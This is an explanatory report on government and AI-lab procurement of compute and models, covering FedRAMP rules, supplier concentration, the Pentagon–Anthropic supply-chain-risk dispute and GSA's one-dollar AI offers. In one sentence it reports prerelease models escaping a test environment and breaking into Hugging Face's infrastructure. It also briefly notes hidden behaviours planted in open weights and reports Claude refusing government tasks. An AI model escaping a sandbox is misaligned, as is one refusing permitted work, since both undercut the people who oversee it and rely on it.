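# How governments and AI labs choose compute and model providers, and what the choices do to security

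## What governments and labs buy, and how a purchase becomes a security question

Governments buy computing power and artificial intelligence (AI) models from private companies, and many of the companies that train those models rent their computing power. The seller of a model is usually its model provider, the company that trained it and decides who may use it and on what terms. Models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and the chips and buildings together are called "compute". The owner is often a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the network. The largest cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time.

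These purchases raise security questions because the supplier's machines process the buyer's documents, its model shapes the answers officials read, and it can stop providing the service. The ten purchases, disputes and failures that follow, mostly from 2025 and 2026, differ in what the buyer handed over to the supplier and how hard it was to take back.

### From chips to applications

AI depends on chips, which companies such as Nvidia and AMD design. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. Data centres house and power the chips, but getting electricity has become slow. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the typical wait for a new American generator to join the grid at about five years, up from less than two in 2008. Cloud providers rent out the chips, and model providers use them to train and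 run their models.

The last layer is the application. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes this stage as software that joins a trained model to prompts, a search over stored documents, tools the model can operate, and guardrails, which check inputs and outputs. An agency that buys a chatbot buys all of these parts. One company can supply several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications.

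A supplier is "upstream" of its customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) scores organisations by how far upstream they sit, based on supplier relationships that a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. TSMC scored highest, at 1.60, while US federal agencies (−0.70) and the US military (−0.67) were near the bottom. The map misses private deals and grew out of searches on 36 model providers, but the low government scores are unlikely to be wrong, because government agencies are end customers. An agency signs a contract with one company, perhaps two, and is exposed to problems at every company upstream of them.

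### Four ways to obtain a model

How much a buyer gives up depends a lot on how it gets the model. The model weights matter most here, because they are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some makers publish their weights, and others can run these open-weight models on their own machines. Most makers of frontier models keep their weights private.

| Way of obtaining the model | Who can read the data | Who can change the model | Who can end the service |
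|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access over the network | The model provider and the owner of the machines it uses | The model provider, at any time | The model provider, its cloud provider, or a government with power over either |
| Resale through a cloud provider | The cloud provider; the model provider too, if requests pass through to it | The model provider makes new versions; the cloud provider decides which to offer | Either company, or a government with power over either |
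| Installation in a classified network | The government and the cleared staff who run the network | Whoever runs the network, by loading versions that the model provider supplies | Whoever runs the network; the model provider can only withhold new versions, support or the licence |
| Self-hosted open weights | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |

With direct access, the buyer's software sends text to the provider's interface and gets an answer back. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, list what this arrangement gives the provider: it can set prices, slow a customer's traffic, step in on safety grounds and collect data on use. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, adds that when a model writes software for a company, its provider sees the source code, the requirements and the business logic, which is more than an ordinary hosting company learns. Encryption protects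 the text on its way, but the model has to work on plain text, so in the usual arrangement whoever runs the machine can read it. A promise not to look, or not to keep what passes through, is a matter of contract. (Some chips can seal the work off from the machine's operator. The buyer then trusts the chipmaker.)

Resale is convenient because the agency often already has a contract with the cloud provider. It also lets customers use a model without dealing directly with its maker. Cen and colleagues report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft. Buyers need to know whether the cloud provider runs its own copy of the model or forwards each request to the model provider, because forwarding means a second company reads the data.

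A classified network has no open connection to the internet, so the model provider delivers the weights, and the government or a cleared contractor runs them inside the network. The provider then can't turn the model off remotely or see what users ask it. It still has influence through how it trained the model and what it declines to supply later, since an installed model soon falls behind if it isn't replaced.

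Self-hosting involves the supplier less than any other option, but the buyer has to run and guard the machines. Klotz notes that open models lag behind the best commercial ones and that in-house installations tend to get improvements late. Whoever trained the model could still have planted a hidden behaviour in it before publication. The buyer also has to download the weights, often from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In July 2026, according to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, OpenAI's prerelease models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

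### Reasons for choosing, and kinds of harm

Five factors explain most of these choices. Capability is what the model or machine can do on the buyer's own tasks. Price includes what the buyer pays now and what it will pay after any discount ends. Compatibility is fit with the software, contracts, approvals and staff skills the buyer already has. Politics means the wishes of a government, either the buyer's own leaders or a state with power over the seller. Safety covers evidence that a system resists attack and that its model behaves acceptably, along with any limits on use that the buyer or provider insists on.

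Klotz draws seven factors from business research on outsourcing, including cost, lock-in (when switching is so expensive that the buyer stays even if a better choice exists), speed, compliance and the buyer's own skills. The list leaves out politics, which is reasonable for a firm choosing accounting software but much less so for a defence ministry. Fletcher and Khan see public purchasing as a policy tool in its own right, because the checklists and audit requirements in government contracts determine in practice which systems count as trustworthy.

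The harms come in three kinds. Loss of secrecy means that someone reads what they should not, such as an analyst's questions, the documents attached to them or the model's weights. Tampering means that someone alters the data, the model or its answers. Loss of service means that the system is unavailable when the buyer needs it. Security specialists call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability.

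When a provider replaces one version of a model with another, the answers an agency gets from it may change overnight, even though nobody has attacked the system. This falls under dependence risk rather than tampering. Dependence risk is the harm a buyer would suffer if a supplier, or a government with power over it, withdrew, changed or degraded the service.

Loss of service is also easy to underrate, because buyers tend to look at price. In Akimitsu's equation, if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a one per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Some chips need gallium, a metal that China produces almost alone. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep rise in its price would barely change that cost, but the chips cannot be made without it. A benefits office's software could well depend in the same way on a cheap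 model subscription.

### What an authorisation covers

Governments deal with some of these security questions through authorisation, an official decision that a service may handle government data at a given level of sensitivity. In the United States, the main programme for cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. It reviews a service once, and many agencies then rely on that review.

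FedRAMP and the agency make separate decisions, and FedRAMP changed its vocabulary in 2026 to keep people from confusing them. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP now issues a "certification" instead of an "authorization". The agency still decides whether to grant an Authorization to Operate. Certification has four classes. Class A is a stepping stone for newcomers, and B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels.

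Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the review covers every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the service relies on another company's components, the provider must explain why and how it limits the risk. For classes B to D, an independent assessor must have finished an assessment within the previous three months. The programme's newer track, 20x, also requires at least two automated checks for each security indicator in class C and four in class D (FedRAMP, 2026). Class A requirements are much lighter, and a recent commercial security audit can meet most of them.

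A FedRAMP authorisation is decent evidence about how a provider guards data, but poor evidence about the model. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), a draft on how to speed up reviews of generative AI, stated that the process does not certify the nature or quality of what a service does, or that it suits an agency's needs. It left those judgements to agencies, as FedRAMP's current guidance still does. FedRAMP does not cover software that an agency installs on its own systems and that the provider does not run.

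How changes are handled matters more for AI than for most software. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives adding models to an already approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change, as long as no new service gains access to federal data. The provider notifies customers within ten business days after finishing the change, so an agency can have access to a model that it has not tested and that nobody has assessed separately. A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as by training on it, is "transformative" and requires 30 business days' notice before work starts.

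The 2026 rules treat loss of service less strictly than the other two harms. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. The deadline for a first report ranges from 15 minutes, for serious incidents in class D, to one business day. For outages, providers keep a status page that goes back at least 30 days. The certification rules also offer little assurance that a supplier will continue its service. FedRAMP says providers "should" give 120 days' notice before they cancel a certification, but the rules use "must" for obligations, so the notice is only a recommendation.

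After approval, the agency is responsible for monitoring the system. FedRAMP warns in its guidance, "Do not expect FedRAMP or other agencies to monitor these systems for you!" Yet agencies are also supposed to treat a provider's certification package as "presumptively adequate evidence" of the provider's work. This avoids a lot of duplicate paperwork, but if the assessor missed something, every agency that relied on the package missed it too.

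### How many suppliers a buyer really has

The obvious protection against losing a supplier is to have another. Counting names on a list overstates the protection when one supplier does most of the work, so economists use an effective number of suppliers:

N = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If a buyer splits its work among three suppliers in shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the squares of those shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, and one divided by 0.38 is about 2.6, so the buyer is as concentrated as if it had 2.6 suppliers of equal size. If the shares were 90, 5 and 5 per cent, this equivalent number, N, would be about 1.2.

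Antitrust officials multiply the same sum of squared shares by 10,000 and call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each layer of AI.

| Layer | Index (2025–26) | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
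| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | about 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration increases towards the layers that end customers never deal with. The figures at the top of the table are the least reliable. The one for models comes from OpenRouter, a single service that routes requests to many models, and it leaves the smallest providers out of the squaring, which makes N slightly too high. N also depends on what the shares measure. Cen and colleagues, who counted documented relationships between companies, got 27.6 for models, and they expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. These market figures don't quite fit a single agency, which needs the shares of its own workload.

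N also leaves something out, as a second calculation shows. Suppose an agency uses two model services, each down 0.5 per cent of the time, and can move its work between them instantly. If the failures are independent, both are down together 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, or about 13 of the 525,600 minutes in a year.

If both services run in one cloud region, meaning one provider's cluster of data centres in one area, and that region is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the agency loses both services for at least 8.76 of the year's 8,760 hours. The services' own coinciding faults add only about eight minutes. The joint downtime is about forty times what it would be if the services were independent. The effective number of model suppliers is 2 in both cases, but the joint downtime here depends mainly on the effective number at the cloud layer, which is 1. The region would have to be down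 for less than about 13 minutes a year before the services' own coinciding faults caused more of the joint downtime than the region did.

The same arithmetic gives concentration risk, the chance that many buyers are harmed at once because they rely on the same few suppliers. It works for accidents but not when a supplier decides to leave or a government orders it to, because those events do not happen at a steady rate.

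### Whether AI is easier to swap than other software

Klotz is hopeful that customers should be less locked in to AI infrastructure, by which he means models, cloud computing and development tools, than to ordinary business software. A company that runs its accounts on a big vendor's package is stuck with the vendor's data formats and customisations, and with the work routines that have grown up around them. He argues that AI customers should find it easier to switch, because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the customer's code can move from one to another.

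Klotz has in mind only a company that stops buying finished software and writes its own with AI coding tools. If the model provider disappears, the company still owns the code, and the code still runs. An office whose caseworkers ask a model questions all day has no such protection. Unlike Klotz, Fletcher and Khan suspect that switching becomes more expensive as developers and organisations build around one provider's interface. Neither side has measured this. Klotz calls his framework conceptual and untested, and Fletcher and Khan call their claim a hypothesis.

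The hopeful argument holds for a model in a running service only if the buyer has other models that do its own tasks about as well and that it is allowed to use. Chinese open-weight models made up about 66 per cent of the use that Akimitsu found on OpenRouter in July 2026, so a government that bars them has fewer alternatives than an effective number near nine suggests. When frontier models are grouped by the developer's country, the index for the first part of 2026 is 5,539, which is equivalent to fewer than two effective countries.

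The replacement also has to work well enough in use. Klotz himself points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so AI work needs its own checks. A buyer that changes models has to repeat those checks, with prompts tuned to the old one. It can do this fairly quickly if it has kept a set of test cases from its own work. Otherwise, it will learn about the differences from its users.

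Switching also depends on approval, and FedRAMP makes some changes easier than others. Adding a new model to an AI service that already has approval requires only a notification after the fact. Adding a new third-party AI service counts as a transformative change, for which the provider must give 30 business days' notice, and a service without certification must first go through the whole certification process. The easiest swap is therefore between models offered by the same cloud provider, which leaves the buyer dependent on the shared cloud, as in the downtime example.

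When a supplier fails, all its customers move at once, so the remaining suppliers also need enough spare chips to take them. Concentration in the upper layers weakens the argument, most of all for the labs, which buy compute directly. By the estimate Akimitsu uses, one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that do the training, which alone caps the effective number of suppliers at about 1.35. A lab that wants a second kind of chip has to adapt software written for the first, and the second kind may well come from the same TSMC packaging lines.

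## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over terms and a forced change of model

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements gave it four suppliers of frontier models, but it relied on Anthropic alone for its classified work. Less than eight months after the announcement, it ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products.

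### How Claude got into classified work

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, mostly inside other companies' products. One of those companies is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that government customers could use Claude within Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud for classified data. Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence reports on one screen so that commanders can find and follow targets. Adding a language model to Maven lets analysts ask questions about that material in plain English.

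Compatibility therefore strongly influenced which model units used, because those already working in Maven got Claude as part of it and never had to pick a model provider.

The department vetted Anthropic at length. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits over the dispute, listed the checks in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP authorisation at the High level and the department's own approval to handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Each time Anthropic delivers a new model, the cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers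 with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security customers. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or change an installed model. It limited use through contract terms that were looser than those for commercial customers. Military users could analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations with Claude, but the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks its target and strikes without a person deciding. Judge Lin found that nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic under these terms until newspapers reported the dispute over them.

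### "Any lawful use"

That argument began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff AI models for unclassified work. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had separate reasons for the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. This is an objection to the word "lawful", since a clause that permits every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does. A buyer may overrule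 a supplier on either limit, but most buyers want to know when a maker thinks its product isn't fit for a job, as Amodei did with weapons.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The order made the term in dispute with Anthropic a requirement for every company selling AI services to the department.

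Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said he had many other vendors to choose from, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars its products from covered contracts. He might instead force it to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs.

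Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that depended on it six months to stop. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork followed Hegseth's post. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, dated his four-page risk memorandum 2 March, one business day after the post. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March under two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products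 from all its systems within 180 days.

*Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (Reuters, published by Newsmax, 2026) described this as the first public designation of an American company under these laws. Civilian agencies did not wait for the formal documents. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on 27 February. Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The advice was sensible, but it would have been more useful before the decision to drop the supplier.

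### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice, because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the designation under section 3252 and the two social media orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the section 4713 designation. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The section 4713 designation therefore stayed in force, which was enough for the removal to continue.

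The final rulings split the same way.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the exclusion can reach | The department's national-security systems | The department's information technology, and possibly civilian agencies' after a review across government |
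| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September, 2 to 1: lawful |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts. Congress passed it in 2010, fearing that counterfeit parts and malicious code would enter military systems through global suppliers. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. A company that states its terms openly and defends them in emails for three months is hard to count among them. Lin thought treating a stubborn vendor as a potential adversary would leave the law with no limits.

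The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. It read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover any arranging or controlling of a product, whatever the company's reasons. (Anthropic's lawyers quoted this part of the opinion in their request for a rehearing, covered in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.) On this reading, a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks is manipulating the product's design, and its conduct meets the definition if the refusal would deny the military a function it needs.

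According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges disagreed little about motive. The majority accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 also requires malice, which would make this designation unlawful too.

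The text favours the majority in two ways. Congress wrote "any person" in the later law where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier one, and it attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and lawyers usually read a general phrase in that position as covering only similar acts. The consequences of the majority's reading also count against it, because nearly every software company designs its product not to do certain things. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would be a supply-chain risk if it said it would cut off a government customer that didn't pay. If intent is irrelevant, such a company's main protection is the required finding that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do.

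The two courts treated that requirement very differently. Lin found stock phrases about milder measures and no sign that anyone had considered one. The department could have simply stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover. She also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The department's rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court dealt quickly with the argument about milder measures and excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent.

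On free speech, the judges disagreed about the department's motive. Lin found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Katsas found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The timing can't settle the question, because Amodei's public statement was also his refusal. The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority's view, since Hegseth tied the threat to the contract term two days before that statement, although newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks. Hegseth's ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors supports Lin's view. A department that only wanted different terms would not need such a ban, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

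On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" on every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December, so the panel's ruling stands for now.

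The exclusion's reach is unsettled. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

### Could Anthropic have interfered?

In his memorandum Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration on 17 March he called this "reasonably likely". A week later he had dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk in model updates. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that an installed copy of Claude doesn't change by itself, that Anthropic has no way to reach it, and that a new version is a separate model that replaces the old one after the department has tested it. Claude ran on closed networks, which protect against a remote switch-off.

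Anthropic could still change the model through updates. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered versions.

Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The same fear applies to every company that trains a model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only concern specific to Anthropic was whether it could trust the company.

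A supplier that has objected in public is perhaps somewhat less trustworthy. A company that thinks a use is wrong has a motive to train its model against it, and a test might miss a refusal that appears only in rare combat situations. But a company planning to do this in secret would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system. If the department is worried about a poisoned model, it should also worry about code written by that model.

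The majority also had evidence that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Judge Lin examined what appear to be the same events and gave them much less weight. The refusals in her record happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation amounted to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Nobody recorded whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's legality, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

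Katsas's strongest passage, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), is about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. That danger is real, but it comes from training, so a model that has learned to refuse a request will refuse it even if the contract allows "any lawful use." The replacements come from companies that also train their models to decline some requests, so the department has to test them for unwanted refusals just as it had to test Claude.

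### Moving to other models

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. In May 2026 the department made agreements with several rival suppliers for its classified networks, and it reportedly cut the time needed to add a new supplier from 18 months or more to under three months.

Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had changed models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out on about 1 September, so the department narrowly missed its own deadline. Work in Maven and Palantir's other software had moved months earlier, probably because that software sits between the users and the model, so Palantir could change the model for everyone without retraining users. Vincent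 doesn't say what was in the last tenth, but the last systems to move in a migration tend to be custom-built.

Accounts of the models' quality differ, and none of them is a measurement. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had a stake in the answer, and he was comparing new models with an installed one whose maker was being replaced. An official who uses GenAI.mil said that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude. GenAI.mil is also unclassified, so the complaint doesn't bear on Maven. Another official was pleased enough with AI to refuse to see any staff work that had not been through it at least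 once.

A fair comparison would require running the same set of real tasks through Claude Gov and its replacements. The department already tests new models against baselines, so it could have done this, but Michael gave reporters only his impressions.

### What under three months does to assurance

A single onboarding time combines three separate parts of assurance. The department vets the company's owners, staff and ability to protect secrets. It also authorises the system on which the model runs and tests the model itself.

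Anthropic's 18 months were spent on the company. If the department has sped up by processing forms faster, running the steps in parallel or placing new models on cloud systems it had already approved, it may have lost very little. Approval should also be faster for a supplier that already has cleared staff. If the department has shortened its examination of the company or its tests of the model, the loss could be serious, and outsiders would have trouble seeing it until something went wrong. The reported figures don't show which of these happened.

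Two other changes increase the testing that the department needs. The first is the number of models. If three suppliers each deliver a new version every two months, the department has 18 models a year to evaluate, instead of the six it would get from a single supplier. The second is the "any lawful use" term. Anthropic had excluded two uses for which it thought its model wasn't ready, and a buyer that respects such exclusions doesn't have to test the model for those uses. Once the contract permits everything lawful, the department alone has to establish whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets. It took on that job while it was hurrying new models onto its networks.

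More vetting of the old kind would not have prevented the break with Anthropic, though, because it covered secrecy and tampering, and the relationship ended over terms of use. The department had accepted those terms for as long as it had used Claude Gov. Anthropic had passed the 18-month vetting and got its authorisations. According to the evidence in Lin's case, it had heard only praise for Claude's performance from government customers outside the contract talks. The formal finding that Anthropic was a danger came four days after Hegseth's announcement.

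### Limits on use, or reliance on one model

Michael has made both of the government's arguments. In March he wrote that a supplier's restrictions were an unacceptable threat. In September he told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and that this was a mistake whatever one thought of the dispute.

The complaint about restrictions has some merit, because commanders can't stop to ask a company for permission. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department called for authorisation in real time. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer. Amodei replied that the exclusions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Even if an exclusion never comes up in an operation, its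 scope is somewhat uncertain, because people will disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance or how much human control makes a weapon no longer autonomous. A contractor such as Palantir, which had accepted Anthropic's terms, might therefore hesitate at a critical moment.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms and could not see whether users kept to them. The Pentagon kept using Claude Gov while fighting Iran, even after declaring Anthropic a hostile party. The harm that did occur came from the government's decision to leave, which led to months of rushed replacement and left contractors unsure what they were allowed to use.

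Reliance on one model explains more, including the six-month phase-out in an order that was otherwise immediate. It also makes sense of Hegseth's two threats, since a buyer's only supplier can be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Lin thought the threats inconsistent because a company can hardly be both. The danger to such a buyer is that the supplier will withdraw, and neither statute was written mainly to address that.

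Hegseth's remark in February that he had many other vendors was true of the contracts signed in July 2025, but not yet of classified work, where the effective number of suppliers was about one. The department has not said how it now divides the work, so outsiders can't tell how far that number has risen.

If the department had used several suppliers, the dispute over terms would have been much smaller. It could have refused Anthropic's exclusions, moved the disputed work to a company that accepted "any lawful use" and kept Claude for everything else. It may still want to do this, because its break with Anthropic was never complete. In April, according to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

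Requiring every supplier to accept "any lawful use" works against the aim of having several suppliers, because it excludes any company that insists on limits, however good its model is. Maven's users also still depend on Palantir, because they get answers from OpenAI's or xAI's models through it.

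## One-dollar offers: how US civilian agencies get their models

Most civilian agencies use much the same AI products as private companies, and the supplier or its cloud provider runs the model. In August 2025 those products became almost free. The General Services Administration (GSA) had been selling agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, at $191 per user a year. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. On 6 August GSA (2025) announced that a whole agency could have it for $1.

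### The OneGov offers

The offer was part of OneGov, a programme that GSA had started in April. Agencies used to buy most software through resellers, each of which negotiated its own prices and terms. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates with the maker for the whole government. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) lists agreements with 13 companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, at discounts of up to 90 per cent, and the AI labs offered far larger discounts.

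| Model | First price | End of the first offer | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | No licence fee and half-price usage until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 30 September 2026, then 31 October | 40 per cent off usage |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | 30 September 2026 | The same offer, extended to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027 |
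| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Still running |

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million staff access to them, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in* (2026). The staff figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the products.

GSA counts the discounts as savings. In September 2026 it put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million employees (GSA, 2026). That is $400 per employee, or about two ChatGPT licences each at the old price. Few agencies would have paid for two chatbots for every employee, so much of the claimed savings is probably a discount on products they would not otherwise have bought.

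Spending figures, by contrast, can understate how far civilian agencies have come to rely on these models. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts. But at a dollar or less per order, 120 OneGov orders would add at most $120 to any total of contract values, even though they opened the products to millions of people.

### What happened when the offers ended

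In August 2026 the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers had about a month left, and GSA had not said publicly what would follow them. Carahsoft, a government IT distributor, listed some of the terms on its website. Gemini customers would have to renew at a price per user. OpenAI subscriptions would not renew automatically, and their price would depend on the number of users. Carahsoft's Anthropic page listed only the end date.

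None of the three labs went back to its old price. OpenAI waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month and halved its usage charges for 27 months from 1 October, with no minimum spend (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). It also opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which brought the number of eligible public employees to about 23 million. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026) and then switched to a 40 per cent discount on usage (ExecutiveGov, *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement*, 2026). GSA could still sell Claude because the courts had blocked the president's order against Anthropic, although the Pentagon still excluded the company. Google has kept its 47-cent price by extending the offer twice, most recently in November (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov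 deal for Gemini*).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers now pay according to use. An agency with 1,000 ChatGPT users, each using $32 worth of the service a month at OpenAI's normal rates, pays half that amount, or $192,000 a year. This is almost exactly what the old licences would have cost. If the discounts lapse at the end of 2028 and nothing else changes, the agency will pay the full $32 plus a $15 licence fee per user each month, or $564,000 a year, nearly three times as much.

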